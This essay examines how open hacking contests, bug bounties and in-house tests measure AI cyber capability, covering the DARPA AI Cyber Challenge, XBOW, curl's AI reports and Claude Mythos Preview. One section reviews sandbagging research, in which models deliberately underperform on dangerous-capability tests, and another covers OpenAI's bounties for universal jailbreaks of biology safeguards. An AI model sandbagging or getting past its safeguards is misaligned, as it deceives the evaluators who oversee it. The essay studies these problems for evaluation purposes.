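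- AI is to hacking what engines are to chess. The author replies that chess players may train with engines but may not use them during a match.
- Players should adapt. The author asks what they should adapt to, and would accept a contest in running AI agents if organisers admitted that it was one.

The complaint about money only partly applies to BSides San Francisco. Include Security found that a $100-a-month Claude subscription could solve almost every puzzle, though too slowly to place in the top ten. Full scores were common, so speed decided the ranking, and teams could go faster by spending more. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can solve would have learned little from the richer teams' extra spending. Heavy spending would be useful to the evaluator on puzzles that cheap attempts can't solve, provided entrants reported what they spent.

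In spring 2026, harder contests still ranked teams by what they could solve. Members of Organizers, a leading team, told Include Security that top events still had good puzzles that resisted AI. Those puzzles may no longer resist the newer models that beat AISI's Zero Energy range.

### Harder formats in autumn 2026

A contest's maximum score is harder to reach when opponents defend their systems and attack in return. In CyberArena, a tournament run by researchers from 2077AI, several University of California campuses and other institutions, two agents compete for three 20-minute rounds. Each attacks the other's services while repairing its own, and loses points if its repairs stop a service from working. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a Chinese account of the project, describes 466 matches among 12 combinations of model and harness.

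GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could all solve the same 30 of the 40 puzzles when nobody was defending. In the third round of the matches, they captured the flags for those 30 puzzles only 52%, 37% and 35% of the time, respectively. Defence explains some of the drop, but the agents also had a short time limit and had to look after their own services.

CyberArena scores agents against each other, so the scores can't reach a ceiling. For the same reason, they don't show how an agent would do against a well-run company, just as a poker program's winnings didn't reveal its worst weakness. The researchers chose all the entries, so the tournament doesn't test what outside teams could add.

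South Korea's government-backed AI hacking-defence contest used outside teams. 안 (2026), in *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*, reports that 260 teams entered and 40 reached the final, where they used four Korean models. A surprise task required them to design and build an agent that could solve security problems by itself. As in the Concordia contest, teams could use only models the organisers had chosen, so the contest is closer to an elicitation contest than events where entrants bring whatever models they can afford.

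### What this does to a human baseline

Evaluators use human results to express a model's ability in terms that people understand, such as a rank or a time horizon. If the people in the comparison also use AI, the model looks weaker than it is.

Suppose an agent solves half of the puzzles that take unaided people 40 minutes. Palisade's method would give it a time horizon of 40 minutes. At the next contest, people use agents and solve equally hard puzzles in 5 minutes, the same drop as in picoCTF's first-solve times. If the agent still solves half of them, its estimated horizon falls to 5 minutes although its ability hasn't changed. An evaluator could mistake the lower estimate for evidence that the model is safer.

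Even an organiser who knows which participants used AI may not know how much of the work it did. Tang and colleagues gave 41 of their human participants an AI assistant and studied the conversations. Before the contest, most of these participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but they most often handed it the whole puzzle. When it suggested a command, the typical user ran it and pasted back the output within 23 seconds. An expert who read some of the logs thought these users were mainly passing messages between the AI and the computer. Their scores therefore can't be used as a human baseline or to measure what the model could do alone.

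Hidden human help causes the opposite error, as the commercial agent's rise from second place to first shows. Evaluators can avoid both errors by timing people under supervision, as AISI has done for some of its tasks, but they lose the cheap supply of human competitors that made contests attractive. They could also use solving times from contests held before 2023, when AI help was rare. But the puzzles from those contests have been public for years, so models may have been trained on the solutions.

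### Requiring a record of the work

One published response comes from CSAW, a student-run security event whose organisers have held contests for AI-assisted hacking since 2023. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, explain that teams in its main 2025 contest could choose one of three ways of working for each puzzle, each with its own evidence:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person directs a language model and submits the complete conversation.
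- Autonomous: an agent decides what to do and does it. People may start, stop or watch it, but not step in. The team submits the agent's full record of actions and results, together with its code.
- Hybrid: people and agents share the work. The team submits both kinds of record, which must show who did what.

The judges check that each flag follows from the recorded steps, and they give no points for a correct flag that doesn't. This check is essential at CSAW because the organisers supply the correct flags with the puzzles so that teams can verify their answers.

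Xi and colleagues used the records to compare the three ways of working on the same 16 puzzles. The 17 human-in-the-loop teams solved 2.7 puzzles on average, the two autonomous teams 5.5 and the three hybrid teams 7.7. The autonomous teams solved none of the reverse-engineering puzzles, while the hybrid teams solved 44% of theirs. With so few autonomous and hybrid teams, the gaps could easily come from differences in the teams' skill or effort.

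CSAW's scores are a weaker measure of the most that AI can do, because solved puzzles made up only 30% of the 2025 score. Creativity made up 50%, and teams could earn a bonus for a well-documented autonomous system even if it solved nothing. An evaluator could keep the contest's evidence rules but change the scoring.

Entrants have to set up logging in advance. Hugglestone and colleagues ran their tests in a desktop program that did not save each of the agent's tool calls, so they couldn't measure how often their harness caught the agent's errors. Judging also takes time. CSAW's main contest had only 22 valid entries in 2025, but picoCTF had 2,978 teams in 2026, too many for judges to read every log.

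## Prizes for finding flaws in real software

In a hacking puzzle, an agent looks for a flaw that somebody planted. An unknown flaw in software that people use could help a real attacker, and an agent that finds one can't have memorised the answer. Tests on real software also have no maximum score, but judging them takes more work because nobody has a list of right answers.

### DARPA's two contests

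DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016. Teams built systems that found, exploited and repaired software flaws without human help. The target software was simplified and ran on an artificial platform. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report by the winners of DARPA's next contest, describes the event as a proof of concept.

That next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025. It used real open-source programs and encouraged teams to build language models into their systems. The fullest account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include organisers and members of three finalist teams, including the winner. *SoK* counts 42 entrants, while CyberScoop reports 90 teams, perhaps because many registered but never submitted a system.

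For the semifinal in August 2024, organisers planted flaws in five programs, including the Linux kernel and the SQLite database. DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of the seven best teams, which had a year to improve their systems before the final. In the final, the systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. All the finalists had agreed to publish their code.

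Most of the planted flaws were new ones modelled on old ones, so that language models wouldn't recognise them from training. Teams could also score by finding real flaws that the organisers didn't know about. The final awarded these points:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's warning is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
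| A grouping of submissions about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Most submissions lost up to half their value if they came late. The organisers also reduced a team's score on each challenge if many of its submissions were wrong. A team lost 6% of its points if half were correct and 13% if 40% were. Both figures fit the formula

share of points kept = 1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of correct submissions. By this formula, a team that was right only one time in ten would keep about 34% of its points.

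The weight on repair suited DARPA's aim of helping defenders, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to which system would be most useful to an attacker. On the scoreboard that programme manager Andrew Carney presented in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the team that came sixth overall had the second-highest score for finding flaws. A bug in its software had cost it most of its points for repairs. Trail of Bits, which came second overall, was fifth at finding flaws.

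### What the finalists found

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to repair | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Many reports of the final give lower percentages, 77% found and 61% repaired, because DARPA originally said there were 70 planted flaws. DARPA corrected the number to 63 in its announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The corrected announcement still says teams repaired 68% of the flaws they identified, but the 43 repaired flaws are 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found.

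The systems searched 54 million lines of code in the final and did much better than in the semifinal. Better models probably contributed, but the teams also had another year to work, three practice rounds and different software to search. The organisers had also changed a semifinal rule that let a team score for a repair only if it had triggered the flaw itself. That rule had held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

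All seven teams found at least one real flaw. DARPA counted 11 repairs for the 18 real flaws, and all 11 repairs were in Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 repairs. The organisers reported the flaws privately to the software's maintainers and kept the details secret until a fix was out or 90 days had passed.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per successful task is hard to reconcile with its other numbers. Carney's slides define a success as a triggered flaw, a repair, a verdict or a grouping, and put the teams' total spending at $359,000. Given the points on the scoreboard, the teams can't have had more than about 700 scoring successes, so the average cost per success was at least $500. The $152 may cover only the $82,000 that teams spent on language models, or it may count duplicate submissions. The total spending comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 different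 flaws, planted and real, that DARPA counted, excluding the teams' two years of work.

### How much the language models contributed

Programmers have long looked for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, without any language model, on the programs from the final. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs.

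The teams' systems found 54 flaws, including 22 that fuzzing had missed. Fuzzing, which is older than language models, could therefore find the other 32. The models probably account for most of the 22, since several teams had added little else to ordinary fuzzing and still found flaws it couldn't. They helped most when a system had information about which code had recently changed, or when only an input in a strict format would trigger the flaw.

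Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using ordinary fuzzing and a simple AI repair agent could have come in the top three if it had run reliably, which few of the competing systems did. One challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space, and it may have crashed the systems that came second and third, which scored little afterwards. The last-placed system ran out of memory early on, after submitting more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw. It finished with 9.6 points, against 392.8 for the winner, Team Atlanta.

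These scores are loose lower bounds on the most that AI could do in 2025. The teams spent only about 38% of the money available to them, and less than a quarter of their allowance for language models. Zhang and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a system had missed a flaw because it wasn't good enough or because it had stopped working. Pooling the teams' results reduces this problem, because a flaw counts as found if any one system found it, even if others had stopped working.

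### XBOW on HackerOne

HackerOne is a platform where companies offer bug bounties. In June 2025 an AI system built by the startup XBOW reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard, and in August XBOW (2025) reported that the system ranked first in the world. The company had first tried the system on hacking puzzles, then on its own tests and open-source programs. It turned to HackerOne because real commercial systems are larger and more complex.

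According to TechSpot, HackerOne ranks people by the number and severity of the flaws they report, and XBOW's score was nearly 25% higher than its closest human rival's. A high score can come from a few severe flaws or many minor ones. If a minor flaw were worth 5 points and a critical one 50, an agent that reported 200 minor flaws would score 1,000, while a person who reported 15 critical ones would score 750. The agent would rank higher even if it could not have found any of those 15.

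Critics quoted in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting* said XBOW seemed to be collecting low-impact flaws and would probably struggle with complex ones. According to TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard* (2025), XBOW submitted over 1,000 reports in a few months. Most people wouldn't have time to write that many. The ranking also doesn't record how much each entrant spent, or how many targets the entrant tried without success.

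XBOW's head of security said the system needed no human input, but the company had built separate software to pick valuable targets from the hundreds of thousands on HackerOne. Choosing targets well is part of an attacker's skill, so an evaluator would want to know how much of the targeting came from the company's staff.

The rank is still good evidence that an AI system could find many real flaws in commercial products in 2025, and the result came from outside the large AI developers. Unlike the startups that Palisade Research had invited to its contest that spring, XBOW chose to compete in public, and did so for months. Bounties may suit startups better than contests do, because hardly anyone notices a newcomer that does badly on HackerOne.

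NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* credits the system, XBOW, with finding 285 vulnerabilities and attributes its success partly to how it checked them. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who works on XBOW, advises people not to trust a language model's report of a flaw, so XBOW verified its findings with conventional software before submitting them.

### Why curl stopped paying

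Many other people who used AI to look for bounties didn't check its findings. Some of their reports went to curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its small group of maintainers, led by Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes their notice, which says bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

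According to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*, most of the AI-generated reports were nonsense, but the maintainers needed a lot of time to establish that. To see why a prize makes this worse, suppose a project pays $500 for each valid report, and one in 50 machine-written reports is valid. Each report earns its sender $10 on average, so if a model can write one for $1, it is profitable to send as many as possible. If each takes two hours to check, the maintainers spend 100 hours for every valid report.

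DARPA's contest had two protections against false reports. It took points away from teams that were often wrong, whereas someone who sends a false report to a bounty program usually faces little penalty. Computers could also do much of the judging by running a submitted input and checking whether the program failed.

Automatic tests are less reliable for judging repairs. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code write repairs for the flaws in DARPA's final, and 53 of them passed every automatic test. Experts who read the code rejected 20 of those 53, often because the repair hid the symptom without fixing the cause. Running the model cost $120, and checking the repairs took a person a week.

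Ending the bounty didn't reduce the number of reports for long, though their quality improved greatly. The maintainers switched to a different reporting system but returned to HackerOne within a month, calling the switch a mistake in Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026). By May, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, Stenberg was seeing a flood of good reports from researchers who used AI well. Good reports also take time to assess, and someone has to fix the flaws they describe.

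Two of curl's 2026 reports came from Anthropic's technology. One was a scan with Claude Mythos Preview, which Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes. The other came from an automated service that Anthropic runs for important open-source projects. These were the maintainers' verdicts:

| Report | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Not bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
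| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic's scanning service, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

All six confirmed vulnerabilities were of low severity. In the November report, 41 of the 45 findings were real problems of some kind, but deciding which of them mattered for security took judgement, and the maintainers had recently raised their standard for that. One of the other four findings recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg also complains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the reports were much longer than they needed to be. In most cases, a person had to write the fix.

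Curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by the time of that article, so these two reports account for at most 7%. Stenberg expects that someone else would have found the flaws in the November report, since many people now have capable models and harnesses. For this one program, outsiders working without a prize found far more flaws than the two reports from Anthropic's technology contained. But there were many outsiders, they had all year, and it isn't clear how many used AI.

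### What the laboratories found themselves

Google's security researchers had developed Project Naptime, the harness that raised scores on Meta's tests in 2024, into an agent called Big Sleep. In early October 2024, Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite that an attacker could probably have exploited. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. The researchers also looked for the flaw by fuzzing but did not find it in 150 hours of processor time. They still thought a fuzzer built for a particular program would probably be at least as effective as their agent.

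The following summer, Google's *A summer of security* reported that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which only attackers knew about. Google had started from intelligence about the attackers' plans. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, the company declined to explain how it had stopped them, so outsiders can't judge how much the agent contributed.

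Anthropic used real software to test Claude Mythos Preview because the model already scored near the maximum on the company's existing tests. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small team used the model to find thousands of serious flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found it during about a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other problems. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

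Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. When it announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) in April, it gave access to 11 partner organisations and over 40 others that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

Anthropic's disclosure rules resemble those of DARPA's contest. Human experts check the most serious findings before Anthropic reports them, and it publishes details within 135 days of the report. In the meantime, it posts cryptographic hashes of some documents, which are short codes computed from the text. When Anthropic later releases a document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the document before posting the hash.

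Checking quickly fell behind the model's reports. By late May, according to an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of the serious ones. They judged 91% valid, but only 62% as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, of which 75 had been fixed, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

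Five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings. Maintainers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier considers it a big problem that Anthropic withholds details while asking people to trust its totals. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

Other organisations' results are some evidence against Schneier's second point. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mythos was also the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. But these results don't show how well the earlier models would have done with more effort or better harnesses.

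### Which route came first

The earliest public demonstrations came from different places:

| Demonstration | Route | Date |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown bug in SQLite | DARPA's semifinal | August 2024 |
| An unknown flaw there that attackers could probably exploit | Google, in-house | October 2024 |
| First place on HackerOne's US leaderboard | XBOW, through bounties | June 2025 |
| Repairs for unknown flaws, without human help | DARPA's final | August 2025 |
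| Severe flaws in every major operating system and browser | Anthropic, in-house | April 2026 |

These are the dates of demonstrations that somebody chose to publish, and a laboratory may have been able to do the same things earlier.

The contest came about two months before Google's work and influenced it. Google's researchers chose SQLite because Team Atlanta had found a bug in it during the semifinal, and they wanted to see whether they could find a more serious one. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outsiders could use too, so Google's advantage was its people and harness.

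Anthropic's advantage in April 2026 was its model, Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues had earlier given the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks, and it succeeded twice. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. An open contest held that month with public models would probably have missed most of this ability, however large the prize. Opus 4.6's two successes also came from a single in-house team, and nobody has published what outsiders could have achieved with the same model on the same flaws.

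## Models and entrants that hold back

A test can understate what a model can do because of a poor harness, a token budget that ran out, or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Either the model or the developer testing it might sandbag. Entrants in an open competition can also withhold what they know, usually for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Models with hidden abilities

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites research in which leading models did badly on dangerous-capability tests while performing normally on others. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, note that models have schemed for strategic reasons, though in scenarios researchers constructed. Evaluators can't easily tell whether an ordinary model's low score comes from sandbagging, because they don't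 know the model's true ability.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Elicitation Game* by training models to hide an ability that the researchers could switch back on. Because the researchers knew what was hidden, they could check which elicitation methods revealed it. They tried prompting, further training, and activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs.

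On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability but steering did not. On a programming task, only further training worked on the models the researchers had made hardest to unlock. Combining methods seemed to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend further training wherever evaluators can do it. The results may have differed because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, whereas a working program needs many correct steps. If so, hacking, which also takes many steps, is more like the programming task.

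This is a problem for open competitions because entrants usually can't retrain a closed model, however many take part. The agents that entrants described to Petrov and Volkov in 2025 used only harnesses and prompts.

A contest that gives entrants only the public version of a closed model may estimate fairly well what criminals with the same access could do, because neither group can retrain the model. It is much less informative about a thief who has stolen the model and can train it. It also provides little evidence about a model that sandbags during tests and might use its full ability later.

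Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, but contests don't always take advantage of this. In the Concordia contest, teams supplied only the harness, even though the model, Gemma 2, was open-weight.

Retraining need not take much data. Taylor and colleagues restored their sandbagging models to full performance by training them on one correct answer to a test question. They warn that this may be harder with a model that sandbags because of its own goals, since theirs had only learned to underperform. The correct answer in their experiment came from a stronger model, which evaluators of the most capable model don't have.

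Detecting sandbagging was harder than removing it. A team asked to identify which of five models were underperforming classified one correctly without retraining the models and two after retraining them. Some of the honest models also improved with retraining, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. An evaluator who only wants a model's best performance can use the higher score either way.

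A public contest on an open-weight model may come too late to affect the model's release. Riegler and colleagues point out that a developer can't recall or monitor weights once they are released, and conclude that the developer should do its elicitation before then.

### Developers with a reason to score low

A developer has a motive to get a low score on a dangerous-capability test, because after a high score it may have to add safeguards or delay a release. It can get a low score by testing its model half-heartedly or by training the model to do badly.

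Evidence that a model is dangerous can hurt its developer's business even after release. In June 2026 a US export-control order suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, reportedly because someone had found a way past their safeguards. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. According to Riegler and colleagues, the government lifted the order about three weeks later, after its own researchers tested the safeguards. Anthropic had argued that the software flaws involved were simple and that other public models could find them too. That may well be true, but a company in this position has a strong interest in saying so.

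The evidence that developers sandbag is weaker than the evidence that they have a reason to. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* cites research that found whoever controls a model can shape its test scores, but this doesn't show that any developer has done so. A developer might also cause hidden underperformance by accident, for example if it tries to remove a dangerous ability and only suppresses it.

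Developers also have some incentive not to hold back, because a high hacking score advertises a capable product. Anthropic publicised Claude Mythos Preview's abilities even though it kept the model from the public.

Independent entrants have less motive to score low because they gain from a high score. A developer that expects outsiders to test its model also risks embarrassment if they get far higher scores from it than its own staff did. Riegler and colleagues want independent parties to have the resources for this testing and developers to publish their test conditions.

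Competition works well against half-hearted testing, but poorly when a developer has trained a model to do badly, because entrants who can only prompt the model may not recover the ability. The developer also decides which version of the model outsiders can use.

### Hoarded flags and saved-up flaws

In a CTF, a team can solve a puzzle and wait to submit the flag. This is called hoarding, and it keeps rivals from knowing how well the team is doing. Some organisers forbid it. Hack Club FERI's contest rules, for example, include "No flag hoarding." Such a rule is hard to enforce because organisers see when a team submits a flag but not when the team found it.

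Hoarding flags rarely changes a final score, since most teams will submit them before the end. But it distorts solving times, which evaluators use to calculate time horizons. Petrov and Volkov counted the human time on a puzzle from when a participant first opened it to when they submitted the flag. If most teams solve a puzzle in one hour and keep the flag for nine more, the puzzle looks like a ten-hour task, and an AI agent that solves it looks far more capable than it is. If the agent's own team hoards flags, the agent looks slower than it is.

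People who find flaws in real products may wait much longer to reveal them. Google used to hold a yearly contest, Pwnium, for attacks on its Chrome software. In *Pwnium V*, Willis (2015) announced that Google was replacing it with year-round rewards of up to $50,000. One reason was that a researcher who found a good enough set of flaws would very likely save it for the contest, leaving users at risk until then. Entrants also had to attend in person on a single day, and only a handful did. A yearly contest can therefore give an out-of-date picture of what people can do, even if everyone eventually reveals what they have.

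### A prize or a private sale

Some people who find a flaw never reveal it, because they can sell it. In NPR's *Hacking For Sale* (2012), the reporter Andy Greenberg said that contests paid up to $60,000 for one attack, while a company that kept the attack secret and sold it to a government could get 10 or even 100 times as much. Even at 10 times the prize, a seller with a one-in-five chance of finding a buyer would make $120,000 on average, twice the top prize.

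The French company Vupen, which sold attacks to governments, faced this choice in 2012. Google withdrew its planned sponsorship of Pwn2Own, a contest in which hackers attack up-to-date products in front of judges, because that year's rules let entrants take part without revealing their full method. Google's *Pwnium* (2012) announced a separate contest that required full disclosure. Vupen entered Pwn2Own but not Pwnium. Its chief executive said, "We wouldn't share this with Google for even $1 million," as quoted in Softpedia's *Government agencies that want to snoop around pay 5 times Google's bounty* (2012).

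The Zero Day Initiative, which organises Pwn2Own, defended the contest's rules. According to CIO's *Google scrubs Pwnium hack contest*, it argued that even $60,000 was not enough to get entrants to reveal the very rare flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain attacks.

Google wanted the details so it could fix Chrome. An evaluator may only need to know whether an attack is possible, and a demonstration in front of judges could be enough to show that. Vupen's choice suggests that asking for less can bring in entrants who would otherwise stay away. But judges who can't see the method may miss a shortcut.

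Raising the prize doesn't always get entrants to attempt a target. In 2024 Pwn2Own offered $300,000 for an attack on WhatsApp that required no action by the victim. *Pwn2Own Returns to Ireland with a One Million Dollar WhatsApp Target* (Childs, 2025) reports that nobody tried, although entrants at the same event earned over $1 million for more than 70 flaws in other products. The organisers then raised the prize to $1 million. One team registered for 2025 but withdrew (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*, 2025).

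The organisers said the researcher was worried that the attack wasn't ready for a public demonstration. WhatsApp told SecurityWeek that the team had no viable attack and had disclosed two low-risk flaws (*$1M WhatsApp Hack Flops*, 2025). WhatsApp's account is plausible, since few people would walk away from $1 million, but the company has an interest in looking secure. The researcher had signed a confidentiality agreement and couldn't give details. The lack of entrants in 2024 is even harder to interpret.

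Companies that build AI hacking agents can also have reasons to hold back. Petrov and Volkov suspect that the startups that didn't take up their invitation had no need to prove themselves in public, or already did so through bug bounties.

### China's restrictions

Governments can also keep entrants away. Pwn2Own introduced a title for its overall winner in 2016. Dustin Childs, one of the organisers, said Chinese companies won the title every time until they stopped taking part (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

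In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, argued publicly that knowledge of undisclosed flaws should stay in China. Yang's *China discourages its hackers from foreign competitions so they don’t help others* reports that at the end of that year the government told another company, Beijing Chaitin Technology, not to take part in foreign contests. No Chinese team came to Pwn2Own in March 2018. The organisers attributed this to regulatory changes, according to CyberScoop's *China’s government is keeping its security researchers from attending conferences*.

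The written rules came later and stopped short of an outright ban. *New Red Tape for Chinese Cybersecurity Competitors (Translation)* (Creemers and Triolo, 2018) presents a government notice dated 5 June 2018. The notice forbids people who enter foreign contests to give foreigners information about flaws that may endanger China's national security or the public interest. People who work on major state or military cybersecurity projects must also notify the police when they take part. The limit on sharing flaws could still affect Pwn2Own entrants, because the contest usually passes the flaws they find to the product's maker, which is often a foreign company.

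Further Chinese rules, which took effect in 2021, require researchers to report flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours, wherever they found them, according to Insurance Journal. China's Foreign Ministry says the rules are meant to prevent leaks and that they explicitly support reporting flaws to manufacturers, including foreign ones. Other governments also keep flaws secret. Greg Austin, who has advised governments on China's cyber policy, says American intelligence agencies keep them secret to use in attacks on systems abroad, though the United States doesn't force researchers to report what they find.

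Chinese hackers kept competing in China, where the Atlantic Council counted 45 to 56 hacking contests a year over a recent three-year period. Entrants at one of them, the Tianfu Cup, earned $1.9 million in 2021 for attacks on products such as Windows, iOS and Chrome. Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy* reports that the event returned in January 2026 after a two-year break, apparently under the Ministry of Public Security, and that the organisers have published little about it.

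Pwn2Own lost its strongest teams between its 2017 and 2018 contests, though the teams still had their skills. Someone who compared the two years' results without knowing this might have thought that hackers were getting worse or products safer. A contest for AI systems could lose entrants in the same way if a government decided that the best harnesses were a national asset.

### What a poor result is worth

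A contest reveals a dangerous ability only if a team that can elicit it enters, the model responds to the methods that team may use, and the team shows what it found. Suppose each step has a two-thirds chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The contest would then reveal an existing ability with probability r = (2/3)³, or about 30%.

Now suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that the model has the ability and that it doesn't. If the contest finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability is

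(1 − r) / (2 − r) = 0.70 / 1.70 ≈ 41%.

The poor result has barely changed the evaluator's estimate. If each chance were 97% instead, r would be 91%, and the same result would lower the estimate from 50% to 8%.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real contest, and they can change from year to year. At Pwn2Own, the chance that a strong Chinese team would enter fell to almost zero in 2018 because of a decision unrelated to the products under attack.

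## Bounties on dangerous subjects, and what gets published

Open competitions spread knowledge as well as collect it. Hackers often publish their solutions after a contest, and DARPA had its finalists publish their whole systems. This is mostly useful when the subject is ordinary software, but if the tasks concerned pathogens, publishing solutions could help someone start an epidemic.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, list four products of a dangerous-capability evaluation that could do harm:

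- Results can show that a new kind of attack is possible and so attract investment in it. Shevlane and colleagues repeat a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it could be built.
- Test questions can become training material for someone who wants a model to be good at the dangerous task.
- Elicitation techniques may also work on similar models that criminals can use.
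- Models that researchers deliberately train in a dangerous skill are themselves a hazard.

Shevlane and colleagues urge particular caution with elicitation techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find, but those are the techniques evaluators hope to get from a contest.

Results can also lead rival developers to cut back on safety work to catch up with a competitor whose next model scores far above their own. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers warn each other promptly about unexpected alignment problems, but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold and save the details until release. A public leaderboard, by contrast, shows rivals even small leads.

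### OpenAI's biological bounties

Since July 2025, OpenAI has offered money to people who can get past the safeguards that stop its models from giving dangerous help with biology. Entrants look for a "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that gets the model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions.

| Round | Product | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
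| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | 5 | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Not announced | $50,000 |

According to OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), the company wanted people with experience in security, chemical or biological risk, or AI red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Applicants gave their name, affiliation and track record, and outlined a plan in 150 words. OpenAI also invited people from a vetted list. Everyone it accepted had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. OpenAI offered a second prize of $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts.

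OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same vetting, prizes and confidentiality, but also required the winning prompt to avoid triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) halved the number of questions and no longer listed the $10,000 prize. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top prize.

The company is more open about other subjects. In March OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for reports of ways people could abuse its products, including problems that don't count as security flaws. OpenAI seems to restrict entry most where the model's answers could themselves be dangerous.

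When OpenAI announced the permanent programme, it didn't report how many people had entered the earlier rounds or whether anyone had won. The higher prize doesn't indicate either. OpenAI may have raised it because nobody had won the lower one, or because it thought a flaw in the safeguards of a more capable model was worth more.

Keeping the prompts and answers secret is easy to justify. OpenAI can try to block a prompt once it knows about it, but the prompt might still work on another company's model, and nobody can take back an accurate answer to a dangerous biological question once it is public. Publishing the number of entrants and winners would reveal much less. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether fifty experts tried hard to win a bounty or hardly anyone attempted it.

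### What the bounties reveal about capability

OpenAI's bounties test whether its safeguards hold, so they provide little evidence about how capable the models are. If nobody wins, the safeguards may have blocked correct answers, or the model may be unable to produce them. A win does show that the model could answer those few questions, provided that somebody checked the answers, but it doesn't show that the model could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

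A bounty without a winner isn't especially strong evidence about the safeguards either. Suppose a prompt has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others. Its chance of working on all of them is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% with ten questions, and 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% with five.

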